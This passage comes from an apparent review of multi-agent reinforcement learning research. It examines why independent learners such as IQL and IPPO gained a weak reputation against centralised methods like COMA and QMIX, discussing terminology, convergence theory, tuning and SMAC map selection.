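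In the COMA paper, published the same year, Foerster and colleagues described IQL as "perhaps the most popular multi-agent learning algorithm" and introduced IAC as "merely a baseline algorithm". They knew of no earlier use of IAC, and the phrase was meant to avoid claiming it as a contribution, not to dismiss it. But they also predicted, before giving any results, that independent learners would struggle to learn coordinated strategies because they share no information in training. The prediction was only partly right, since both versions of IAC eventually learned reasonable policies on 5m, though they needed many more episodes than COMA.

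Three years later, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues wrote of the "purported limitations" of independent learning and called IPPO's success surprising, given how much effort the field had put into methods that use the full state. They asked researchers to revisit whether relative overgeneralisation "really matters in practice", and to improve independent learners as well as value decomposition. Judging by the papers Singh and colleagues sampled, few researchers seem to have taken up the second request. Even MAPPO, which is nearly the same algorithm as IPPO, appeared in only about one in six of those papers.

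Much of this work came from Shimon Whiteson's research group at Oxford. The group proposed COMA and QMIX, two of the leading centralised methods, and built SMAC, the benchmark on which most people compared them. It then published the IPPO paper, whose result did most to revive interest in independent learners. Whiteson co-wrote all four papers, Jakob Foerster the first three and Christian Schroeder de Witt the last three.

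The early StarCraft results in which independent learners lost came from connected teams, so they do not confirm one another independently. The overlap is not a sign of bias, and the group released its raw SMAC data, which allowed Gorsane and colleagues to show how much the choice of maps matters. Later groups also built on the group's code, so the same default settings for IQL probably reappeared in many papers.

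### What authors meant by "independent"

The independent learners that earned a weak reputation were not always the same kind of agent as those in the later recovery. The COMA paper uses "independent" loosely. In its account of earlier work, it lists parameter sharing among the common ways "to take advantage of centralised training", but it also shares one actor and one critic among all the IAC agents and still calls their learning independent.

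Schroeder de Witt and colleagues follow the second usage for IPPO. Hu and colleagues come close to the opposite view, since they count shared parameters and gradients as part of CTDE and their appendix describes IQL under the heading "CTDE algorithms".

Gorsane and colleagues needed consistent names for their counts, so they merged IAC-V, A2C and A3C into "IAC", and the deep Q-networks that played Pong into "IQL". They treated parameter sharing as the norm in cooperative work rather than as a separate category, so their totals combine IQL agents with and without shared weights. Under their definitions, MAPPO could count as independent or centralised, depending on whether its critic receives the full state.

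Whether the agents shared weights matters when citing a result. The IQL agents that lost to VDN in the two-player mazes had separate weights, while those that lost to QMIX on SMAC shared them, as did the IPPO agents that won on SMAC's corridor map. IPPO's success on SMAC is therefore little evidence about agents with separate weights, and IQL's failure in the mazes is little evidence about agents that share them.

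### Explanations for the weak reputation

Researchers cited the lack of convergence guarantees as a reason to distrust independent learners. Foerster and colleagues wrote in 2017 that non-stationarity rules out any convergence guarantee for IQL, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues repeated the point even as they argued for independent learning. The COMA paper proves that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, and adds that the proof needs the centralised critic. But the proof also requires the critic's form to match the actor's, which ordinary deep critics don't satisfy. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* had already given independent policy gradients a guarantee of converging to a local optimum. So the theory explains why researchers expected independent learners to do badly, but not how they actually scored.

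Many experiments have reproduced the failures of independent learners in matrix games, but these failures do not explain well why independent learners had a worse reputation than QMIX, which fails in similar games. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two agents with three actions each earn 12 if both play the first action, lose 12 if only one does, and otherwise earn 0. QMIX learns to avoid the first action. An independent learner with a random partner values every action at −4, so it has no initial preference and learns to avoid the first action as soon as its partner plays that action less often. When Hu and colleagues cut the penalty from 12 to 0.5, QMIX found the best joint action. An independent learner should find it too, since the first action is then worth 3.67 against a random partner and the others about −0.17. QMIX became the most widely used algorithm in the census despite this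 weakness.

Some papers used independent learners as cut-down versions of their own methods. The COMA paper lists both versions of IAC among its ablations, and the SMAC paper ran IQL with QMIX's settings. Such an ablation measures what a new component adds to one design, not how well an independent learner performs with an algorithm and settings chosen to suit it. Readers often took these results as evidence about independent learning in general, but two later PPO studies, by Schroeder de Witt's and Yu's groups, showed that the conclusion did not hold for independent learners using PPO, a better algorithm.

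Changing settings raised QMIX and MAPPO from 0% to 100% on corridor, and reducing exploration more slowly raised Matignon and colleagues' tabular IQL from 0% to 97% in the penalty game. Tuning can therefore produce gaps as large as any between independent and centralised learners. The claim that independent learners usually received less tuning is mostly conjecture. Sunehag and colleagues tried several learning rates for each of their architectures, and Foerster and colleagues chose a key setting that suited the IAC baselines as well as COMA. The clearest known case of a baseline that was not tuned separately is IQL in the SMAC paper.

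Map selection alone can change QMIX's lead over IQL from 2 points to 66. It is harder to argue that SMAC as a whole was unfair to independent learners. Singh and colleagues note that its battles are predictable, which should suit agents that share little information. IQL won no battles on the corridor map in 2019, but IPPO, another independent learner, won 80% a year later. IPPO may have had more training time, but the map itself does not explain the difference.
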